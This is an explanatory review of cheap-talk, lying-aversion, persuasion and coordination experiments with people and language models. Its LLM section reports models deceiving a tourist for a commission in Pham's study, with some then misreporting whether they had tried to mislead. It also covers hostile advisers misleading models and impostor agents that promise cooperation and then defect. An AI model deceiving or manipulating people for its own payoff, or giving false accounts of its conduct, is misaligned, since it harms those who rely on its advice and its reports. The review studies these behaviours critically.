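Uri Gneezy's 2005 paper *Deception: The Role of Consequences* reported the best-known experiment on such lies. The sender knew what two options would pay each player and told the receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose without knowing any of the amounts. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. Gneezy also had other participants choose directly between the same payments, with no message, which shows how many people wanted the selfish outcome.

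| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | People who took B when simply choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

In every row, many people who would have taken the extra money were unwilling to lie for it. Lying was less common when it cost the receiver more and more common when it paid the sender more. This may be because people weigh the harm a lie does, but Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik found that the data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. On that account, a large loss to the receiver reduces lying only because fewer people want the selfish outcome. Matthias Sutter pointed out that a sender who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth, so a count of false statements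 may understate how many senders meant to mislead.

About 78% of Gneezy's receivers followed the message. Nobody had told them that the sender's interests opposed theirs, and following the message was the better choice because about 65% of messages were true on average across the three versions.

Experiments are a harder test of theory when receivers know about the conflict. In *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007), Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz told both players the payoffs and let the sender lie or tell the truth. Senders told the truth significantly more than half the time when the stakes were 2 against 1, but not when they were 9 against 1. In another version, the receiver could pay to punish the sender afterwards. Receivers who had believed a lie punished far more often than those who had disbelieved the truth, although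 the payoffs were identical. People who often punished liars also often told the truth as senders, and the rest, as a group, behaved as equilibrium predicts.

A sender forced to speak may be truthful because honesty feels good or because lying feels bad. *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2009) separated these motives by letting senders pay a small fee to say nothing. The experiment used the payoffs of 5 and 1 from the example above, with 240 students who switched between the two roles over 50 rounds. A selfish sender should never buy silence, since babbling is free. Yet senders stayed silent about 10% of the time, and those who did so more often also sent more truthful messages. This suggests they were paying to avoid a lie, because a sender who only enjoyed honesty would have spoken.

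When senders spoke, 52% of their messages were true with a fee of 0.1 and 54% with a fee of 0.5, and only the 54% differed significantly from 50%. Receivers trusted 55% and 57% of messages. At the lower fee, a receiver who believed every message would have averaged 3.07 points, compared with 3 for one who ignored them all. A sender who always lied would have averaged 3.21, compared with 2.79 for one who always told the truth. People who could see the conflict therefore played close to equilibrium, but were slightly more honest and more trusting than they would be in equilibrium.

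The option to punish moved them much further away, raising the share of true messages to 65% and trust to 77% at the lower fee. Receivers wiped out both players' earnings in 47% of the cases where they had believed a lie and 18% of the cases where they had disbelieved the truth. Of the 60 participants, the 23 who nearly always punished a successful lie sent true messages 88% of the time, compared with 52% for the other 37. Lying aversion is strong in a minority of people and hard to detect in the rest, so a receiver cannot safely count on it in a stranger.

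### A consultant on commission

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) put language models in a similar position. One model played Maya, a blogger in Honolulu, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic local food. Maya knew that one restaurant, Luau, was authentic and affordable, and that another, Coco, was trendy and overpriced. Coco paid Maya a 20% commission on each new guest, and Luau paid nothing. The two talked, Maya recommended one restaurant, and Alex chose where to eat.

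Pham tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B as Maya. In one version, the prompt told Maya to put commissions first and to lie if necessary. The baseline prompt asked Maya to balance business needs against professional reputation. There were three conditions:

- full trust with no history of earlier consultations (30 runs)
- full trust with a shared history (20 runs)
- partial trust with a shared history (15 runs)

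With full trust and a history, three of the four models recommended Coco in most baseline runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85% of them. With partial trust, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended Coco in at most half of the runs. When a model recommended Coco without being ordered to deceive, Alex chose Coco 95–100% of the time.

In the prompts printed in the paper, Pham never tells Alex to believe Maya, despite the label "full trust". Such an instruction would have made these success rates meaningless. Pham tells Alex to evaluate the recommendations critically, and in the version without a history even suggests "filtering truth from falsehood". Alex's prompt is the same in the two conditions with a history. Pham changes only Maya's prompt, adding that Alex knows something of Maya's good and bad reputation. The difference between full and partial trust therefore shows how senders behave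 when they expect suspicion, and is little evidence of how suspicious receivers behave.

Other parts of the prompt did favour Maya. Alex expected to book a place that Maya suggested and had little time to look for alternatives. In the condition without a history, Alex had also paid $200 for the call. Most importantly, Alex's prompt left out the commission. Even the shared history gave Alex little evidence about Maya's advice, since the prompts left out whether earlier dinners had been any good. The closest human comparison is therefore with Gneezy's receivers, who also did not know about the conflict of interest and followed 78% of messages. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's receivers, who trusted 55–57% of messages, had seen the sender's payoffs.

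Alex still seems to have followed advice more often than Gneezy's receivers did, but the evidence is thin. Only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, played Alex. An 85% rate in 20 runs is 17 consultations, and these were not independent because they formed a series with the same tourist. For models that seldom recommended Coco, the success rate comes from a handful of cases. Pham also ran no control in which Alex chose without advice. A tourist who knew only the names might well have picked Luau, the Hawaiian word for a feast.

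Maya's advice was informative on average if she recommended Coco less than half the time, assuming Alex always followed it and would otherwise have chosen at random. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was manipulative in the condition with full trust and a history, while a model that usually recommended Luau was worth listening to.

The baseline prompt did not order Maya to deceive, but it described a blogger whom critics accused of recommending only sponsors, so a model that recommended Coco may have been playing the part. The paper's formula for Maya's payoff does not match the story. It assigns 1 to the authentic restaurant and 0 to the commercial one, then adds a positive bias, which would make Maya prefer Luau. The conflict of interest came entirely from the commission in the prompt. Pham also asked the models ordered to deceive whether they had tried to mislead Alex. GPT-4o always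 answered yes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always answered no, so a model's own account is poor evidence of what it was doing.

### Persuasion with a rule fixed in advance

Maya learns which restaurant is better and is then free to say anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can publicly commit to a rule before learning the facts. The rule sets the probability of each message in each possible state of the world. Once the rule produces a message, the receiver updates its beliefs and acts.

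The leading example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge would acquit everyone with no evidence and convict 30% with full disclosure. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It then reports "guilty" in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite being fully rational and knowing how the investigation produces its reports.

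This scheme fails without commitment. A prosecutor who could choose the report after learning the truth would say "guilty" about every innocent defendant too. The report would then carry no information, so the judge would acquit everyone.

More generally, we can plot the sender's average payoff against the receiver's belief. A rule can split the prior into several beliefs that average back to it, so the sender can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The line from the origin to the top of that step gives the prosecutor an average payoff of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 1, the sender's payoff peaks where the receiver is least certain, so every such line lies below the graph and commitment doesn't help. Commitment helps the prosecutor because the judge's interests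 partly match the prosecutor's, since both want a conviction when the defendant is guilty.

Several teams have based tests of language models on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), one model tried to move another towards a position on a debating topic. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver further, and training by trial and error made a small model about as persuasive as large ones. However, in training the sender saw the true state before writing, and the receiver saw the message but not the rule the sender used to choose it, which makes the setup cheap talk by Kamenica and Gentzkow's definition. The receiver in the main tests was always Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the gains may partly reflect how easily it is persuaded.

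*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) explicitly dropped advance commitment and had the persuading model state its disclosure rule during the conversation. This worked better than strategies not based on the theory. But the stated rule is itself a claim that the receiver cannot check. The paper also acknowledges that genuine persuasion is hard to distinguish from a model's tendency to comply.

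*Information Bargaining* (2025) let the receiver commit as well, for example by announcing how it would respond to each kind of message. The researchers screened five models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the theory well enough to continue. Experiments with these two supported the idea that a sender's advantage comes from moving first, as in bargaining, as well as from knowing more. Because the screening selected models that already agreed with theory, the result is weak evidence of how a typical model would behave.

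In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence. They showed these to models acting as the court, in an order that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with those of a rational court, and small models did worse. But a fixed procedure chose the order, and the court eventually saw all the evidence. The models therefore did not have to judge a sender's honesty, and one that did well could still believe a prosecutor who invented a witness.

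### Do language models discount interested advice?

Large language models can take a speaker's motive into account, roughly as people do, if a short prompt states it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* with three experiments, two adapted from studies of people.

In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. They then saw a number from another player who had an easier image with the same answer. A label described the number either as the player's advice or as the player's real answer, which the model had spied on. Comparing the two separates distrust of the player's motive from distrust of the player's ability. Both models moved less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do, and they responded to competition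 between the players even more strongly than people did. But when they reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved about a third of the way.

Another experiment varied how close a recommender was to the listener and how much the recommender earned, from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared each model's judgements with those of people and of a rational listener, which assumes that the speaker cares partly about the listener's payoff and partly about the speaker's own, and works backwards from the recommendation. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.94 with people's and 0.91 with the rational listener's. Reasoning models did worse, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener was only 0.33.

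A high correlation shows that a model gives more weight to the right speakers, but not that it discounts the others enough, because a model that gave everyone too much weight could still rank them correctly. The rational listener is also not in equilibrium. It assumes that the speaker expects to be taken literally, so in the game with payoffs of 5 and 1 it would do the opposite of what it heard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models are sensitive to motives, but weak evidence on whether they discount as much as theory requires.

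The agreement largely disappeared when the researchers used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Correlations with the rational listener fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to about 0.31 at most. Agreement was generally higher for short segments than long ones, which suggests that other material in the text distracts models from the motive. The correlations may also be low partly because the models sensibly considered what the speaker knew about the product, which the rational listener leaves out.

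A model can know the sender's motive and still be a poor receiver. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) told each player the other's objectives in simulated insurance claims, job applications and used-car sales. The receiver could check some claims at a cost, so this was not pure cheap talk. Models that excelled as senders often lagged as receivers. Receivers earned higher payoffs when given a summary of tactics from the most successful earlier games, so they had been making avoidable mistakes.

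*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measure of how much bad advice lowers performance. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download, avoid a scam listing, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Each worked alone, with a helpful adviser, or with one trying to mislead it. The adviser, GPT-5, knew the right answer, and the models did not know its aim. They succeeded in about 71% of tasks alone, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. There were only 24 tasks, but all six models did worse with bad advice.

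On these averages, listening helps only if fewer than about a third of advisers are hostile. The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the recommended actions at 0.54 on average when the adviser was helpful and −0.47 when it was hostile. Robinson and colleagues attribute the failures to naive trust. Asking may have prompted scrutiny that the models don't otherwise apply, but that would still mean they had the ability and did not use it.

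Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the roughly 41 points lost to bad advice, but made almost no difference on the coding tasks. A more elaborate remedy had the model choose an action without seeing the advice, rate the recommended action separately, and follow the adviser only if the adviser's estimated reliability exceeded the model's own. This recovered 36 points but lost 17 of the 20 points gained from good advice. If half of all advisers were hostile, a model with this protection would succeed about 70% of the time, no better than if it ignored every adviser.

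## Partners who must act together

Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who goes after it while the other chases hares gets nothing. Game theorists call this the stag hunt. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts, talking beforehand should make no difference, even though both hunters prefer the same outcome.

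### A promise that a cautious partner would also make

Aumann's version has these payoffs, with the first hunter's payoff first:

| | Second hunter: hare | Second hunter: stag |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: hare** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **First hunter: stag** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Hunting the stag together gives a higher payoff, but choosing the stag is much riskier. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability p expects 9p from the stag and 7 + p from hares, so the stag is better only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at one half, expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from hares. For this reason, economists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

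Now one hunter says, "I'll hunt the stag." The promise is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it, the speaker earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling. A speaker who secretly plans to hunt hares would make the same promise, because hunting hares earns 8 if the other hunter goes for the stag and 7 otherwise. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

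In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, which gave priority to the one with higher payoffs for everybody. By 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone.

Joseph Farrell had already considered the objection in a 1988 paper. He found it compelling if the speaker chooses an action before sending a message, since a hunter who has settled on hares will say "stag" anyway. He thought the case less clear if the message comes first. A speaker who has said "stag" and expects to be believed does best by then hunting the stag, so lying makes sense only for a speaker who doubts that the listener will believe the message. According to Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, Farrell thought a listener should believe a statement if it was self-committing, while Aumann required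 it to be self-signalling as well. Charness notes that both views are internally consistent, since the answer depends on what the players believe about each other.

An aversion to lying could also make the message "stag" credible. In Aumann's game, a hare hunter gains only one point by luring the other player towards the stag, so people who would give up more than a point to avoid a lie would admit that they planned to hunt hares. Charness draws a similar conclusion from a model by Sjaak Hurkens, in which even a slight aversion to lying is enough for a single speaker to bring about the better equilibrium.

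### Three experiments with people

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross ran an early test in 1992. Players chose between two neutrally labeled actions, a risky one equivalent to the stag and a safe one equivalent to the hare. Hare always earned 800 points. Stag earned 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair chose stag together without messages. Pairs did so 53% of the time when one player announced an intention, and 90% when both did. The second announcement probably helps because a player who announces an intention but hears none still does not know whether the other will take the risk.

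These payoffs do not test Aumann's objection, because a player who plans to hunt hares earns 800 whatever the partner does and so has no reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997; journal version 2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared two games with 160 people at the University of Manchester. The first game used the 1992 payoffs. In the second, a player who hunted hares earned 700 if the partner also hunted hares and 900 if the partner hunted the stag, so a cautious player had a motive to mislead. Players met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer before acting.

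Without messages, most players in both games came to choose hare. With messages, they promised stag about equally often, in 86% of announcements in the first game and 81% in the second. But when both players had promised stag, both kept their word in 137 of 148 cases (93%) in the first game and only 32 of 130 (25%) in the second.

Talk did not even raise earnings in the second game. With talk, both players hunted the stag in 18.5% of pairs, up from 5.5% without it, but the share in which only one did rose from 27% to 47%. These shares imply that average earnings fell from about 649 points per round to 638, while in the first game they rose from about 684 to 886. After exchanging promises in the second game, players who trusted their partner and chose stag earned about 496 points on average, when hare would have earned them about 799. Those promises were manipulative, whether or not the players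 who made them had planned to break them.

Clark and colleagues also tried a third game, in which a hare hunter earned 900 if the partner hunted hares and 700 if the partner hunted the stag. Honest announcements were now in everyone's interest, and pairs in which both players promised stag kept their word in 18 of 25 cases. Yet only about half of all announcements were for the stag, and play settled on hares. The researchers calculated that, given how others behaved, announcing hare was the better choice, because the safe outcome paid almost as much as the best one. Credible messages can therefore help partners settle on the worse equilibrium.

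Charness tested the objection at a university in Barcelona. One player in each pair, the sender, wrote an intended move on a slip of paper. Participants played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. The experiment used three sets of payoffs, including Aumann's multiplied by ten. Senders promised stag 95% of the time, and when they did, senders and receivers each chose it 94% of the time. Pairs reached the better outcome in 86% of rounds with messages and 16% without.

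With Aumann's payoffs, this trust was only just worthwhile. Senders kept 79 of 89 promises to hunt the stag (89%), and a receiver gains from believing them only if they keep more than 87.5%. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders kept only 7 of 71 promises to cooperate, so a written promise alone was not enough to bind people.

To test Farrell's point about timing, Charness had some senders commit to an action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. These senders still announced stag 82% of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57% of those cases. Of the six groups of six people, two almost always hunted the stag, two soon gave up on it, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Under a conservative statistical test that counts each group as one observation, these results differ significantly from those with the message first but not from those with no messages.

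| Experiment | Who sends messages | Does a hare hunter gain if the partner hunts the stag? | Both hunt the stag, without messages | Both hunt the stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 1992 | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, 1992 | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
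| Charness, message before action | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action before message | One player | Yes | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results favour Aumann, although messages had some effect there. The Barcelona results favour Farrell on whether people believe the promise and why timing matters. The payoffs cannot explain the disagreement, because Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs of the second Manchester game and pairs still reached the better outcome 84% of the time. In Manchester, both players in a pair sent messages, they used computers, and they came from a different population. Charness mentions all three differences but does not say which explains the disagreement.

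The results may also be fragile because the threshold for trust is so high. If fewer than seven in eight people keep their promises, a listener does better by hunting hares. Speakers who expect that response should hunt hares too, so a small difference in initial expectations could lead one group to hunt stag and another to hunt hares. The split among Charness's action-first groups fits this explanation.

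### When each partner has a different favourite

Suppose two firms must choose between their technical standards. A firm earns 3 if both adopt its standard, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they choose differently. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes. A firm that plans to use its own standard wants the other to know, so announcing that plan is both self-committing and self-signalling. If only one firm can speak, it can announce its own standard, and the other does best to follow.

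If the firms can't communicate and nothing marks out either standard, theorists usually look at the equilibrium in which both randomise in the same way. Let q be the probability that a firm insists on its own standard. A firm that insists earns 3(1 − q) on average, because it earns 3 only if the other gives way. A firm that gives way earns q on average, because it earns 1 only if the other insists. A firm is willing to randomise only if these averages are equal, so q is 3/4. The firms coordinate when exactly one gives way, which has probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5%. Each earns 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would earn by giving way to a partner that always insisted.

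Farrell analysed what happens when both players in such a game first announce their intentions at the same time. If exactly one firm says it will give way, the announcements fit together and both firms carry them out. If both insist or both give way, they have settled nothing and return to randomising, which is worth 0.75 to each. Let r be the probability that a firm announces its own standard. It is indifferent between the two announcements when

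3(1 − r) + 0.75r = r + 0.75(1 − r),

which gives r = 0.9. The announcements fit together with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the firms still coordinate 37.5% of the time, which adds 30.75 percentage points. One round of talk therefore raises coordination from 37.5% to 48.75%, and each firm's average payoff from 0.75 to 0.975.

A second round of announcements would raise coordination to just under 50%, and no number of further rounds could raise it above 50% in this kind of equilibrium. Giving way never earns a firm more than 1, and each firm expects the same from insisting as from giving way, so neither can average more than 1. Together they average at most 2, and they earn 4 between them when they coordinate, so they can coordinate at most half of the time. If a firm earned 1.1 instead of 3 when its own standard won, the limit would be about 95%. Farrell shows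 more generally that talk of this kind cannot produce complete coordination if interests conflict even slightly.

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) compared silence with messages from one player, one round of messages from both, and three rounds from both. Messages significantly increased equilibrium play. They worked best when only one player could send them, and conflict was more common when both could. Farrell and Rabin cite this team's experiments to support the idea that more rounds of talk produce more coordination.

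In the same team's 1992 stag hunt experiment, two-way messages worked better than one-way messages, the reverse of the result in the battle of the sexes. A reply in a stag hunt can remove the first speaker's doubt, but in the battle of the sexes the second speaker will probably ask for the outcome it prefers instead. Someone designing a channel for two agents therefore needs to know whether they are more likely to distrust each other or to disagree about the goal.

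### One word among four language models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a stag hunt for three rounds. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted hares, the stag hunters earned 0 and the hare hunters earned 3. In some groups, each agent first broadcast a single word.

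In groups with one of each model, cooperation was 0% without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou reported 48.3% cooperation with the one-word channel in the version published in conference proceedings in March 2026. A follow-up study that Lahlou co-wrote gives 96.7% for the same experiment. The later figure is probably correct.

Payoffs from a second set of groups, each made up of two pairs of related models, suggest an error in the original figures. The main results list these groups' cooperation as 52.2% without messages and 50.0% with them. But messages raised their average payoff from 17.9 to 30.0 points, with no variation between groups. Over three rounds at 10 points each, groups can get that result only if everyone hunts the stag every time, and an appendix gives the rate as 100%. Allowing for rounding, 96.7% and 100% are double the original 48.3% and 50.0%. The doubling therefore seems to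 come from the calculation, not from the models' behaviour. One possible cause is that each agent makes two moves per round when it can talk, a word and an action, so dividing stag choices by all moves would halve the rate.

The agents quickly settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. But the prompt told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate, so the instruction may account for some of the increase. A control with irrelevant words would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the messages. Lorè and colleagues used such a control in their study of smaller models, which also includes a stag hunt.

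This game does not test Aumann's objection either, because an agent that hunts hares earns 3 whatever the others do. No agent in these LLM experiments had a selfish reason to promise to hunt stag and then hunt hares. The closest human comparison is the 1992 experiment, in which two-way messages led to the better outcome 90% of the time.

Requiring all four agents to cooperate makes the results more extreme. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt it too. An agent that treats their choices as independent must therefore think each of them more than 67% likely to hunt the stag, whereas with a single partner the threshold would be 30%. A 0% rate in silent groups may therefore reflect only moderate doubt about each partner. Small lapses also matter more in larger groups. If every agent hunts the stag 95% of the time, independently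 of the others, a pair succeeds in 90% of rounds, a group of four in 81% and a group of six in 74%.

### An agent that says "stag" and hunts hares

The follow-up, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), extended the game to five rounds and ran 720 trials with six model families. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced some of the original models in two of the three line-ups. In some trials, a simple program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hares replaced one or two agents. Computer scientists call a component that behaves arbitrarily or maliciously "Byzantine", hence the title.

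With such an impostor in the group, the four agents can never all hunt the stag, so the group's cooperation rate is 0% whichever models are playing. A more useful measure is how often the other agents hunted the stag, which the table gives for the original four models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impostor | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One impostor | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
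| Two impostors | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One impostor that hunts hares half of the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Even without an impostor, all four agents hunted the stag together in only 77% of rounds, although individual agents chose to hunt it 89% of the time. With an impostor, almost every agent trusted the messages in the first round and earned 0 instead of 3. The messages were manipulative in that round and remained so for any agent that kept acting on them.

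Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama usually did not switch and averaged 0.45. An agent that trusts once and then hunts hares for four rounds averages 2.4, so Mixtral and DeepSeek did about as well as any agent that began by trusting could. In one fifth round, Qwen hunted the stag again after writing that an agent had hunted hares throughout, but that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

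The size of the group doesn't explain this persistence. Qwen didn't switch away from stag permanently in any of the 11 trials with a single partner that promised stag and broke its word every round. However, an agent that returned to stag even once counted as persistent, so the label includes agents that occasionally tested a partner as well as those that steadily trusted it.

Other models were harder to classify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently in all 17 trials with groups of four, but in only 8 of 14 with groups of six. GPT-4o hunted hares from the first round in 12 of 27 trials, before anyone had broken a promise. *When Agents Lie*, a study of other repeated games, similarly reports that some models treat announcements as binding while others treat the same announcements as cheap talk. Most of the models in the stag hunt date from 2024, so newer ones may divide differently.

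El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may leave them open to exploitation, though they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of training from those of model size or design. "Exploitation" is a slightly misleading word for this game, because the impostor earns 3 from hares whether or not anyone believes it. Its lies lower the others' payoffs without raising its own, so the experiment is a good model of sabotage but a poor model of a competitor seeking an advantage.

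The impostor that hunted hares half of the time earned 2.64 points per round, 11% more than the other agents' 2.37. Any agent could have earned 3 by hunting hares in every round, so the impostor also did worse than it could have without deceiving anyone. El Mir and colleagues nonetheless treat the 11% difference as a gain from deception.

The judgement about which models behaved sensibly could reverse if the stag took three hunters instead of four. When all four are needed, an agent that knows one of them will never hunt the stag is wrong to keep hunting it. If three were enough, the three honest agents could carry on without the impostor and earn 10 each, so switching to hares would be the mistake. El Mir and colleagues accept that the unanimity rule may have magnified the harm from a single defector.

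### Channels that hide some of the messages

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see, this time without an impostor. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the hub agent saw everyone's messages, and the others saw only the hub's. The researchers told some groups about these limits but not others. The percentages show how often all four agents hunted the stag.

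| Visible messages | Agents knew the arrangement | Agents did not know |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Unaware agents in a ring cooperated perfectly despite missing a quarter of the group's messages, so missing messages alone did not prevent cooperation. El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse of cooperation in the other groups to agents' reasoning about what unseen players might intend. They warn that telling agents how their network is arranged can itself undermine cooperation.

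The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the prompts differed in other ways. The unaware agents did not know how many players there were. Even when every message was visible, cooperation was 100% with the number left out and 70% with it included. The prompt for groups that knew about the limits also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and it asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could have raised doubt and lowered cooperation. Finally, the unaware agents saw no past actions by players whose messages were hidden, so they could have missed a defection that would have made them cautious. A cleaner test would change only the sentence that discloses the limit.

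In a further set of trials, the researchers put an impostor into a star whose members knew the arrangement. The other agents hunted the stag in 13% of their choices when the impostor was the hub and 28% when it was not, compared with 24% in the same kind of star with no impostor. El Mir and colleagues conclude that deception and restricted channels compound each other. But cooperation was already so low without an impostor that adding one away from the hub made no clear difference. Only an impostor at the hub, whose messages were the only ones the others saw, reduced it further.

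## Small models whose play steadies when messages are allowed

In theory, cheap talk affects what players do by changing what they believe. A language model might also act differently just because a message adds words to its prompt, even if they carry no information. We can look for this effect in a game where beliefs about the other player should not affect a player's choice.

### A game with nothing to discuss

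In the game called Harmony, one action is best whatever the other player does. Here is one version, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player: A | Other player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a player thinks the other will choose A with probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, from choosing A and p from choosing B. A is better by 3 + p, which is positive for every p, so a message that changes p changes the player's expected payoff but not its best choice.

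Repetition complicates this slightly because players can base later choices on earlier ones. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) points out that repeated Harmony has other equilibria besides always choosing A. But none of them can give a player more than 5 points per round, so two players who want points have no reason to stop choosing A.

### What happened when small models could talk

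Lorè and colleagues included this version of Harmony in their September 2026 study, along with the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and Snowdrift, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. They tested four small models that anyone can download. Gemma 2 has 9 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), Granite 3.3 has 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 have 7 billion each.

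Two copies of the same model played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. The prompt used one of six framings: a neutral one, or a story about rival firms, friends, colleagues, nations, or companies negotiating environmental policy. The researchers ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

When messages were allowed, each agent wrote one short sentence before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written. The prompt told agents not to disclose their action or strategy, which discouraged the most useful kind of message, a plain announcement of what the agent would do.

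The outcome was the switching rate, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent chose differently from the round before. An agent that always makes the same choice scores 0. Suppose an agent instead picks A with probability p in every round, independently of earlier rounds. It switches when it picks A then B, or B then A, so its expected switching rate is 2p(1 − p). This is 42% when p is 0.7, and it peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. Independent random choice therefore can't produce an average rate well above 50%, whatever the value of p, so if the rate is that high, something must be pushing the agents away from their previous action.

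The average switching rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and rose significantly in five. The average fall was 45.8 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, 51.6 in Snowdrift, 38.7 in the stag hunt and 43.5 in Harmony. Messages therefore reduced switching in Harmony about as much as in games where they could in principle matter.

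The agents also earned more with messages. In Harmony, they chose A in 90% of rounds with messages and 70% without, which raised average earnings from 3.40 to 4.43 points per round. An agent that wanted points needed no information to choose A, so the higher earnings alone don't show that the messages were informative.

### Two models that alternated

Most of the average effect comes from two models. The table gives switching rates, and its last two columns show the number of significant changes among each model's 24 combinations of game and framing.

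| Model | All games, silent | All games, messages | Harmony, silent | Harmony, messages | Steadier | Less steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.4% | 11.3% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite | 91.7% | 18.2% | 92.7% | 15.5% | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 11.0% | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon | 37.0% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 10 | 2 |

Qwen and Granite account for about 87% of the average fall. For Gemma and Falcon alone, it would be about 11 points.

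Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents switched actions in every round after the first. In Harmony, both agents did so in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs, and most of these pairs alternated between both choosing A and both choosing B. An agent in such a pair averages 2.5 points per round, half of what it would earn by staying with A. The agents were not retaliating, because if each had copied the other's last move, pairs that started on the same action would have stayed on it, and pairs that started on different actions would have alternated out of step.

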